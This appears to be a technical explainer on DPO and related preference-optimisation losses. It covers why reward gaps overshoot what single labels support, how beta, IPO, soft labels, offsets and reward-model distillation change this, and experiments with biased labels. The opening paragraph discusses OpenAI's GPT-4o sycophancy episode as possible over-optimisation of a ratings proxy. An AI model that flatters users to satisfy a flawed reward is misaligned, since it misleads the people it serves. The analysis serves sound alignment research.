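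In other respects, the GPT-4o case is a weaker match for over-optimisation. OpenAI published no reward curves or KL divergences, so nobody outside the company can tell whether quality first rose and then fell, or whether stopping earlier would have helped. The company also changed what it rewarded rather than optimising the same reward harder, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. Experiments with gold reward models exclude this kind of failure because their labels are right by definition and only the proxy can be wrong. In the GPT-4o case, the ratings themselves may have been a poor guide to what was good for users, so a policy that matched them perfectly, with every reward gap at its target, could still have been sycophantic.

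## How training passes the reward gap that the labels support

Correct labels, like wrong ones, can make training overshoot a pair's target gap. Suppose again that 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, so the target gap is 1.39, but a developer asks only one annotator. There is an 80% chance that the annotator chooses A. That label accurately reports the annotator's preference and agrees with the majority, but it makes the observed share of labels for A 1 instead of 0.8, and the gap that best fits a share of 1 is infinite.

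A single label records which response is preferred but not by how much. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the standard DPO loss ignores the strength of a preference even when annotators rate it.

### The infinite-gap argument

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO has no natural stopping point on such data. Their argument needs three premises:

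- Each pair has one label, or several that all agree.
- The model is flexible enough to widen the gap for one pair without narrowing it for another.
- The loss is logistic.

If a pair has implicit reward gap $m$ and a share $p$ of its labels favours A, the slope of its average loss with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. When $p = 1$, the slope is $-\sigma(-m)$, which is negative at every finite gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. Because the model is flexible, fitting the other pairs does not limit this gap, and the best-fitting gap is infinite.

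The formula for the optimal policy turns this gap into probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi^*(A\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}\; e^{-m/\beta}.$$

As $m$ goes to infinity, the ratio goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$. In that limit, the optimal policy never produces B, although a fifth of annotators prefer it, and the KL penalty does not prevent this. The penalty also weakens well before the limit, because the same change in probability changes the log-odds more near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.33% adds 0.41 to the target gap, as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

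Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the prediction on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each of the three pairs, with the labels forming a consistent ranking. The policy was a table of three numbers, trained for 18,000 steps with several values of $\beta$ and ten random seeds for each. DPO drove the probability of the top response towards 1 at every value of $\beta$.

The infinite reward gap also minimises the loss of a separate reward model, so in principle RLHF has the same problem. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the problem is milder in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

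### Policies that minimise the loss

An infinite gap can have more worrying effects than making the policy too sure of A. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the policies with the lowest loss can be much stranger than an overconfident one. They drop the prompt for simplicity and assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response.

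Their Proposition 1 states that for every global minimiser of the DPO loss, every labelled pair and every $\beta > 0$,

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} \to \infty.$$

The arrow indicates that the loss approaches zero but no finite parameters reach that minimum. By Corollary 1, if the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is a minimiser exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and each preferred response keeps a probability above zero, however small.

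Suppose that the data contain one label, for A over B, and let C stand for all other responses. These two policies both have a loss of zero:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Policy 2 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |

Policy 2 almost always produces responses that no annotator has seen. The corollary shows that such minimisers exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. If each response has its own parameter and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities, gradient descent on this one label raises A's parameter, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When the probabilities start equal, training ends close to policy 1.

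In a network that shares parameters between responses, the update for A and B also changes the probability of C. Rafailov and colleagues tested a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step, with a sequence of actions standing in for a response. They first trained it to imitate the preferred sequence, then trained it on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, some sequences outside the data gained substantial probability, and both sequences in the pair became less likely. A later section covers the fall in the probability of preferred responses.

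### Too few pairs to determine the policy

Rafailov and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a lack of constraints. They write DPO as a logistic regression whose unknowns are the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of all possible responses. Each labelled pair adds one row to the data matrix, with $+1$ for the preferred response, $-1$ for the rejected one and 0 for every other response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens, but 100,000 pairs give only 100,000 rows. The log-ratios can therefore change without affecting the loss, as long as the difference within each labelled pair stays the same.

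In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) give the simplest such change, which is to multiply the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor. If the policy halves both probabilities, their ratio and the loss stay the same. The freed probability has to go to other responses, and no term in the loss determines which ones.

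Even without overshoot, a policy can minimise the loss while almost always producing a response that has no labels. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, one label favours A over B, another favours B over A, and a third response, C, has no labels. The best-fitting reward gap between A and B is zero, which is finite and matches the labels. A policy that produces A half the time and B half the time reaches the minimum loss, but so does one that gives A and B equal, tiny probabilities and almost always produces C.

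A finite target for the reward gap therefore does not remove the ambiguity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this for their method, IPO, which has such a target. If the reference policy can produce three responses and the data cover only two, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

### One pair with one label

The simplest case of overshoot has an exact solution. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives a single training step for a model in which the log-ratio of a response is linear in the parameters $v$, apart from a normalising constant that cancels within a pair. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. The gap is then $m = \beta\, v\cdot\delta$, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\delta$ to $v$. The step therefore widens the gap by

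$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2\,\sigma(-m).$$

Let each step advance a clock $t$ by $\eta\beta^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. For small steps, the gap then grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^m$ and integrating from $m = 0$ at $t = 0$ gives

$$m + e^{m} - 1 = t.$$

In the table below, the training loss is the loss on the single label for A. The expected loss is the average over new annotators, 80% of whom prefer A.

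| Time | Gap | Predicted share for A | Training loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4.4 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 29 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 152 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 22,035 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2.00 |

The reward gap passes its target of 1.39 at time 4.4 and keeps growing, because the only label favours A over B. By time 29, the implicit rewards predict new annotators' choices slightly worse than an even guess, although the training loss has improved throughout. The gap later grows more slowly, with each extra unit taking about 2.7 times as long as the last, but it never stops growing.

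### What beta changes

The clock depends on the square of $\beta$, so $\beta$ has a large effect on how fast the gap grows. Suppose that at $\beta = 0.1$ each step advances the clock by 0.01. The gap then passes its target after about 440 steps and reaches 5 after about 15,200. At $\beta = 0.05$, with the same learning rate, it takes about 1,750 steps to pass the target and 61,000 to reach 5. Fisch and colleagues likewise argue that $\beta$ can limit how fast training approaches their degenerate minimisers but cannot change where it is heading.

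A higher $\beta$ restrains the policy when the target reward gap is finite, because the policy's shift in nats is the gap divided by $\beta$. If the best-fitting gap is infinite, the corresponding shift is infinite for any finite $\beta$.

In the derivation of DPO, $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty in the original objective, but in practice developers tune it for stability and for the strength of the alignment (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) analyses why tuning $\beta$ can have surprising effects.

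The $\beta$ in the DPO loss depends on both the KL coefficient and the noise in annotators' choices. If those choices are noisier by a factor $s$, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes $\sigma(\Delta r/s)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient divided by $s$. Preference labels alone are not enough to tell the KL coefficient and $s$ apart. Because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient, lowering it has the side effect of acting like a lower learning rate.

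Kruzhilov models the end of training with a tolerance $\tau$. An update stops mattering once the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio difference, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, drops to $\tau$. Setting the two equal gives the gap at which training stalls and the corresponding shift in nats:

$$m_{\text{stop}} = \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \text{shift} = \frac{m_{\text{stop}}}{\beta}.$$

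If $\beta$ is at most $2\tau$, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the policy hardly moves. The shift is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\,\tau$ and shrinks as $\beta$ increases further. Lowering $\beta$ to let the policy move further may therefore make it move less.

Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The table gives results on about 1,920 held-out pairs. Each shift is multiplied by $\beta$ to convert it into a reward gap.

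| Beta | Mean shift (nats) | Mean gap | Gap exceeded by 5% of pairs | KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.75 | 3.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 (one run) | 12 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 0.01 |

The mean shift rises and then falls, as the model predicts, and so does the KL divergence. The formula fits the shape of the curve, but the mean shifts are only about a third of those it predicts for a single isolated pair.

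Measured in reward units, however, the gap grows with $\beta$ over the whole range. At $\beta = 0.3$, one pair in twenty has a gap above 9.6, which implies that fewer than one annotator in 14,000 would prefer the other response. We don't know the true target gaps for these pairs, but it is hard to believe that annotators would agree so strongly on so many of them. The policy in this run stayed close to the reference policy, so a low KL divergence is not evidence that the reward gaps are near their targets.

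The loss is an equally poor measure of drift, because it depends only on the gap after multiplication by $\beta$. A shift of 100 nats at $\beta = 0.01$ and one of 50 nats at $\beta = 0.02$ both give a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov trained models with these two values of $\beta$ on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and chose learning rates that cancelled the difference in gradient size. From the end of the first epoch, the validation losses differed by at most about 0.005. However, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and the run that drifted less had a length-controlled win rate of 62%, compared with 49% for the other.

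Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by $\beta$ to separate $\beta$'s effect on the learning rate from its statistical role. This does not change the minimisers, so it does not stop the reward gap from exceeding what the labels support.

The accidental role matters most with plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient, and Kruzhilov calculates that this largely cancels the extra factor for $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.2. Low values of $\beta$ can still do harm in practice. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports a sweep from 0.2 down to 0.002 at a fixed learning rate, in which standard DPO's average score on 11 benchmarks peaked near $\beta = 0.02$ and fell rapidly below that.

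### Why real gaps stay finite

The gaps Kruzhilov measured were all finite, as they are in any real training run. The premises of the infinite-gap argument hold only partly in practice, and training ends before the gaps can grow without limit.

Collecting more labels for each pair is the most direct way to expose disagreement between annotators. If 80% of annotators prefer A, the chance that all labels agree is 52% with three labels, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Once the labels conflict, the best-fitting reward gap is finite, but it is still a rough estimate. With five labels, it is 1.39 if four favour A and 0.41 if three do.

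Labels on different pairs can also conflict if the pairs share responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best-fitting gaps are all zero. The best-fitting gaps among a set of responses are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If each response occurs in a single pair with a single label, no chain leads from the loser back to the winner, so the gap is not finite.

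Shared parameters can also limit the gap, as repeated labels do, because they prevent a neural network from adjusting each pair's gap independently. Suppose ten pairs each offer a choice between a short answer and a long one, and annotators chose the short answer in eight of them. If the model cannot tell the pairs apart, the loss is the same as for ten labels on one pair, and the gap settles at 1.39.

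The protection fails when the model has enough capacity to tell the pairs apart. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) approximates the network as linear in its parameters near the starting point, which turns DPO into a logistic regression with shared parameters. If some single update can widen every gap in the training set at once, which is the standard assumption for such problems, the update's direction converges to the one that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given update size. The size itself keeps growing, and the gaps grow with it.

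A model with far more parameters than training pairs can usually find such an update. Fisch and colleagues consider this the normal situation because preference datasets tend to have one or a few labels per pair, while policies can have billions of parameters. In that case, sharing parameters changes how fast each gap grows but doesn't limit its size.

That leaves early stopping, which works on any dataset but applies one stopping time to all pairs. For example, three pairs might have true preference probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, each with a single label for the majority's choice. If their reward gaps grow at the same speed, stopping at time 4.4 leaves all three at 1.39. This matches the target for the second pair, but is more than three times the first pair's target of 0.41 and well short of the third pair's target of 2.20.

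Reward gaps also grow at different speeds. At a given gap, the growth rate is proportional to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, so if two responses differ twice as much in their features, their gap reaches any given size in a quarter of the steps, whether or not annotators feel more strongly about them. To stop each pair's gap at the right size, the loss needs a separate finite target for each pair. Fisch and colleagues take these targets from a reward model's scores.

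## Losses that give the reward gap a finite target

To hold a reward gap at the size the labels support, a loss must have its minimum at a finite gap even when a pair has only one label, and that gap must be the correct size. DPO meets only the second condition, and benefits from it only when each pair has many labels. Most of the losses proposed to replace DPO meet the first condition.

### Bradley-Terry consistency

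Let $\ell(m)$ be the loss on a label for response A when the implicit reward gap in A's favour is $m$. The loss on a label for response B is then $\ell(-m)$. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, the expected loss is

$$p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m).$$

A loss is Bradley-Terry consistent if, for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, this expression is lowest when $m$ equals the log-odds of $p$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

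$$\frac{\ell'(-m)}{\ell'(m)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At the log-odds, the right-hand side equals $e^m$. A smooth consistent loss must therefore satisfy $\ell'(-m)/\ell'(m) = e^m$ at every gap, so the gradient from a label for B must be $e^m$ times as large in magnitude as the gradient from a label for A, or four times as large at a gap of 1.39. The logistic loss satisfies this condition because $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$.

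A hinge loss, such as the one SLiC uses, fails to make the reward gap between responses A and B reflect the size of the majority that prefers one of them. While the gap is smaller than the margin, a label for A and a label for B move it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it grows to the full margin in the majority's favour whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

### Soft labels in DPO

In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed a variant of DPO known as cDPO, which replaces each yes-or-no label with a soft label $c$. This is the estimated probability that the preferred response really is the preferred one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give the loss for a pair as

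$$-c\log\sigma(m) - (1-c)\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is the logistic loss for a pair on which a share $c$ of the labels favour the preferred response. Its slope is $\sigma(m) - c$, so its minimum is at the log-odds of $c$. A soft label of 0.8 puts the minimum at 1.39, even if the pair has only one label. In the previous section's time units, cDPO with $c = 0.8$ has a gap of 1.38 at time 29 and never passes 1.39, while DPO's gap is already 3.3 at time 29.

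cDPO is Bradley-Terry consistent if $c$ is the true preference probability of each pair. But basic cDPO uses one constant $c$ for the whole dataset, chosen to reflect how noisy the labels are. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% of preference labels to be incorrect or ambiguous. A developer who set $c$ to match these noise rates would give every pair the same target reward gap, between 0.41 and 1.39. That is too low for a pair on which 99% of annotators agree and too high for one on which they split evenly.

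A constant $c$ also distorts the target when the labels already show disagreement. With a share $p$ of labels for A, the total weight on A is

$$q = cp + (1-c)(1-p),$$

and the minimum moves to the log-odds of $q$. If $c = 0.9$ and 80% of the labels favour A, then $q = 0.74$ and the gap settles at 1.05 instead of 1.39. The labels had already accounted for the disagreement, and the smoothing counts it again.

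### IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a family of objectives that reward a policy according to an increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that its response wins a comparison, and subtract the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the same as for DPO and RLHF. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds, which have no upper limit, with the probability itself. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating a response from the policy that generated the data, so it cannot exceed 1.

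With the coefficient $\beta$ included in the gap, the IPO loss on a labelled pair is, up to a constant factor,

$$\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

A label for B contributes $(-m-\tfrac12)^2$, which equals $(m+\tfrac12)^2$. With a share $p$ of labels for A, or a soft label $p$, the expected loss is

$$p\left(m-\tfrac12\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(m+\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

Its derivative is $2m - (2p-1)$, so the minimum is at

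$$m = \frac{2p-1}{2}.$$

This gap is finite for every $p$, including 1, but it equals the log-odds only when $p$ is one half. The last column of the table converts IPO's gap back into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Share who prefer A | Log-odds | IPO's gap | Share implied by IPO's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
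| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Part of this difference is only scale. Near an even split, the log-odds are about four times IPO's gap, and a developer can make up that factor by lowering IPO's $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.025$, IPO shifts a 60% pair by 4 nats, almost the same as DPO's 4.1 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. But no choice of $\beta$ makes the two losses match on all pairs. With the same settings, a 99% pair shifts by about 20 nats under IPO and 46 under DPO.

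IPO does not use the Bradley-Terry model, so failing the test does not mean its derivation is wrong. Its minimum is the exact solution of a different objective, and in some cases that solution looks more sensible. In the earlier example with only two possible responses, DPO's optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ almost never produces B, although a fifth of annotators prefer it, while IPO's produces B about 5% of the time.

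A more practical weakness is that most pairs have only one label, and for these pairs IPO sets the same target of ½ whether the preference is slight or strong. As in DPO, the model has to learn the difference from similar pairs whose labels disagree.

Fisch and colleagues criticise how IPO combines labels across pairs. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C. IPO can fit both labels exactly, with gaps of ½ and ½, so A is ahead of C by 1. If a third label says that A beats C, its target is also ½, and the best compromise between the three labels shrinks the gap between A and C from 1 to ⅔, even though the new label favours A.

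The smaller gap is the correct one under IPO's objective. If a response beats an identical copy of itself half the time, A's average chance of winning against the three responses is 5/6 and C's is 1/6, a difference of ⅔. The incomplete data made the gap too large. Preference datasets rarely compare every pair among a set of responses, so such errors are probably common.

In the toy problem with these three labels, DPO always drove the top response's probability towards 1. Starting from equal probabilities, IPO's minimum gives that response a probability of 45% at $\beta = 1$ and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$, so the coefficient still controls how far the policy moves. In the language-model experiments described earlier, IPO declined less than DPO but still over-optimised.

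Papers scale IPO's margin differently, which makes their settings easy to misread:

- Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave the coefficient out of the gap and use a target of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 nats at $\tau = 0.1$.
- The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) puts the coefficient inside the gap and uses a target of ½.
- Fisch and colleagues write the target as $1/\tau$, or 10 nats at the same nominal setting.

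The first two targets describe the same policy, but because the error is squared, using the smaller target divides the loss and its gradient by 100 at $\tau = 0.1$. A learning rate that suits one version may therefore not suit the other.

A finite target also limits how far the policy can correct its starting point. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability. This happens whenever the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ nats. If the reference favours it by 20 nats, a policy with zero IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$ still favours it by 15.

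### Margins that depend on the strength of a preference

Some datasets record how strongly annotators prefer a response, and several methods add that strength to the DPO loss as a margin. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset $o$ from the gap:

$$-\log\sigma(m - o).$$

A stronger preference has a larger offset $o$, which acts as a soft lower bound on the reward gap $m$ but does not cap it. The slope of the loss is $-\sigma(o-m)$, which is negative at every finite gap, so with one label the minimum is still at infinity. In the derivation, $\sigma(m-o)$ is the probability that the reward difference, with random noise added, exceeds the offset, and a wider gap always raises that probability.

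The offset shifts the logistic curve sideways. With an offset of 1, the reward gap passes 1.39 at time 2.5 instead of 4.4, and late in training it is about 1 larger than under DPO.

Disagreement among annotators does make the optimum finite, but a positive offset then moves it away from the log-odds. If labels for A and for B both carry an offset $o$, the pushes balance when

$$p\,\sigma(o-m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(o+m).$$

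For $p = 0.8$ and $o = 1$, the solution is 2.15. The table gives the gap at the minimum for each of these losses. The log-odds of the true probability are 1.39 throughout.

| Loss | One label, for A | Many labels, 80% for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | 1.39 |
| cDPO with c = 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DPO with an offset of 1 | Infinite | 2.15 |

Offsets can still improve training that stops early. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and compared DPO with and without offsets at 14 values of $\beta$. The Pareto front consists of the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence. Runs with offsets made up all of it when training used 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs and 66% of it when training used 7,500.

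In a second task, reducing toxic language, offsets cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while plain DPO barely changed it. The advantage narrowed at 10,000 pairs. The evidence is weaker for summaries of Reddit posts. The model with offsets won between 48% and 62% of its comparisons with DPO across five sampling temperatures, but each figure is based on only 100 prompts.

The offset in these experiments was the logarithm of the score difference, which is negative when the difference is below 1. In the film-review task, two reviews that the classifier put on the same side of neutral always differed by less than 0.5, so their offset was below −0.69. A pair with a score difference of 0.3 has an offset of −1.2 and starts with a push of 0.23, compared with 0.5 under DPO. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a weaker push on pairs with similar scores.

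*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, adds a scale $q$ for each prompt, which a small network predicts and which always lies between ½ and 2. In one version, the loss for a pair with strength rating $k$ is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{m - ak}{q}\right),$$

where $a$ converts ratings into reward units. A second version divides only the gap by $q$ and leaves the margin alone. The paper describes the margins as soft penalties, and indeed the slope of the first version, $-\frac{1}{q}\sigma\big((ak-m)/q\big)$, is negative everywhere. Neither version has a finite optimum for a single label.

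A larger scale weakens the push while the gap is below the margin but prolongs it once the gap is above. When the gap exceeds the margin by 3, the push is 0.005 at $q = ½$, 0.05 at $q = 1$ and 0.09 at $q = 2$. The paper considers it possible, but does not establish, that large scales mark the prompts on which annotators are least certain. If they do, the loss pushes longest on the prompts where the labels least support it.

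The paper's results suggest that strength margins alone add little. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a reward model compared each policy with DPO on 800 prompts. Fixed margins won 54.8% of comparisons, and margins with the learned scale won 55.8%. Dividing each log-ratio by response length gave win rates of 56.6% without the learned scale and 65.3% with it. Each policy trained for only 150 updates, so the location of the loss's minimum may have had little effect.

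### Copying the gap from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues use score differences as actual targets. They first train a reward model $r$ on the preference labels, then train the policy to reproduce its gaps, a procedure they call reward model distillation:

$$\Big(m - \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The loss for each pair is lowest when the policy's implicit reward gap equals the reward model's gap. The pairs need no labels at this stage, so a developer can add as many new responses as the reward model can score. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is also optimal for the RLHF objective with the same reward. The proof does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. With fewer pairs, the loss still sets targets only for the differences in reward between responses, whereas Cal-DPO, covered in the next section, sets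 a target for each response.

The targets are finite because a network's scores are finite, but they need not equal the log-odds. On isolated pairs with one label, the reward model's loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap it reaches depends on when training stopped and on its training on similar pairs. Distillation therefore moves the problem of when to stop training from the policy to the reward model. The problem is easier there because held-out labels can reveal errors in scale. For example, among new pairs to which the reward model assigns a gap of 1.39, about 80% of the labels should agree with it.

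NVIDIA developed a closely related method, reward-aware preference optimisation, for its Nemotron-4 340B model. A reward model had ranked most of the preference pairs, and many rejected responses were nearly as good as the preferred ones. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), DPO overfitted on such pairs and needlessly "unlearned" good responses. Three rounds of the new method produced the final model.

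Sun, Zhang and colleagues later turned the method into a general framework. Let $b$ be the reward model's gap multiplied by a constant $\eta$, which the developer chooses. The policy's gap $m$ can approach $b$ under either of two measures of distance. One is half the squared difference, as in distillation. The other compares the preference probabilities that the two gaps imply:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(\sigma(b))\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(\sigma(m))\big).$$

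Its slope is $\sigma(m) - \sigma(b)$, the same as that of cDPO with a soft label of $\sigma(b)$, so it is in effect cDPO with a separate soft label for each pair, supplied by the reward model. Plain DPO is the special case in which $b$ is infinite. Both distances are smallest at $m = b$, so both put the gap at the log-odds if $b$ equals the log-odds. For $b$ to equal the log-odds, the reward model needs the right scale and $\eta$ must be suitable.

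When the reward gap overshoots its target, the squared distance pulls it back much more strongly than the KL distance does. With a target of 4.6 and a gap of 7, the slope is 2.4 for the squared distance and 0.009 for the KL distance. A section below covers the weak pull of logistic losses at large gaps.

Even so, the KL distance did better in experiments by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. They used the scores of a reward model with 340 billion parameters as the ground truth, so the targets were correct by construction. For each of 120,000 prompts, they paired the highest-scoring of several responses with a random one. They then trained Llama 3 models and measured how often the reward model scored their responses above the starting model's.

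| Training on fixed pairs | Win rate, 8 billion parameters | Win rate, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Target gap, KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Target gap, squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |

DPO, whose target was infinite, did at least as well as methods with the judge's exact gap as their target. On a second set of prompts, the KL distance was slightly ahead for the smaller model and slightly behind for the larger one. These results count against any claim that a finite target improves quality by itself. But the experiments did not test a finite target under the conditions where it should help most, because the labels contained no noise and the experimenters selected each method's best checkpoint on validation prompts, which gave DPO the benefit of early stopping.

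### When the reward model is wrong

In practice nobody has the true judge, and a policy that copies a reward model also copies its mistakes. If the reward model gives the 8-of-10 pair a gap of 3, distillation holds the policy's gap at 3. If the reward model overrates long answers, the policy will too.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues give an example of the damage a poor reward model can do, though their policies trained on their own new responses instead of fixed pairs. Using the KL distance, the 8-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 78.6% when the true judge supplied the reward. With a reward model trained on the preference pairs, it reached 57.3%, well below the 70.5% that DPO achieved on the same pairs. The learned reward kept rising as the true reward fell. The experiment did not include distillation from the learned reward model on fixed pairs, so it doesn't show how much of this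 damage would also occur with distillation.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their answer is to train against a family $\mathcal{S}$ of plausible reward models and to maximise the improvement over the reference policy under the least favourable one:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

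They simplify this by exchanging the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed $r$, the best policy is the familiar optimum $\pi_r$. Writing $r$ as $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The penalty cancels the first term on the right and leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r)$, so the pessimistic solution is the optimal policy closest to the reference policy in this KL divergence.

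The exchange is valid only if the family also contains the weighted averages of its members, a condition that the published theorem omits. For example, if the family contains only $r$ and $-r$, the best worst-case policy is the reference policy, which is optimal for their average but not for either one alone.

The training loss is an approximation. For each batch, it uses the reward model whose gaps the policy already matches best, and it adds a penalty proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. In a simplified analysis of one pair, adding the same penalty to DPO makes its optimal gap finite, at $\log(\alpha-1)$, where $\alpha$ is $\beta$ divided by the penalty's weight. With $\alpha = 5$, the gap is 1.39 for every pair, however strong the preference, as it is in cDPO with $c = 0.8$.

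### Experiments with biased labels

Fisch and colleagues tested whether distillation withstands misleading labels by building datasets with a known bias towards long or short summaries. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel every pair. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of the pairs whose lengths differed clearly. They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs, in which the longer summary won 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of the time. Every label still matched the oracle's preference, so the bias came only from the choice of pairs.

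They trained small PaLM 2 models for 10,000 steps on each set and scored the summaries with the oracle. They compared DPO, IPO, DPO with the KL penalty, distillation from one reward model (with and without the penalty), and distillation from a family of five reward models. The single reward model was trained on the same biased set as the policy. For the family, they drew five subsets in which the longer summary was preferred 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained one reward model on each.

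All the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO on the four sets where the longer summary won at most half the time (p < 0.01). These sets were harder because their bias ran against the oracle's. Distillation from the family of five reward models generally did best there. On the sets where the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and again beat DPO and IPO significantly. DPO with an added KL penalty did not consistently match distillation, which suggests that the copied targets mattered more than the pessimism.

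The single reward model's success partly answers the objection about inherited errors. That model was trained on the same skewed pairs, yet a policy trained to match its reward gaps did better than one trained directly on the labels. Fisch and colleagues also tuned DPO and IPO fairly, trying seven settings of each method's coefficient and selecting models on validation data.

With unbiased data the benefit nearly disappeared. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the win rate against the starting model was 65.8% for the family, 65.6% for the single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the family won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

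The family's success depended on the experimenters knowing what the bias was. When short summaries dominated the training set, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on sets favouring long ones. This correction works only if some member of the family lacks the error, which the experimenters ensured by deliberately varying length across the training sets. When they instead built a family from checkpoints of a single reward model's training run, they found no improvement.

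## Calibrating the reward of each response

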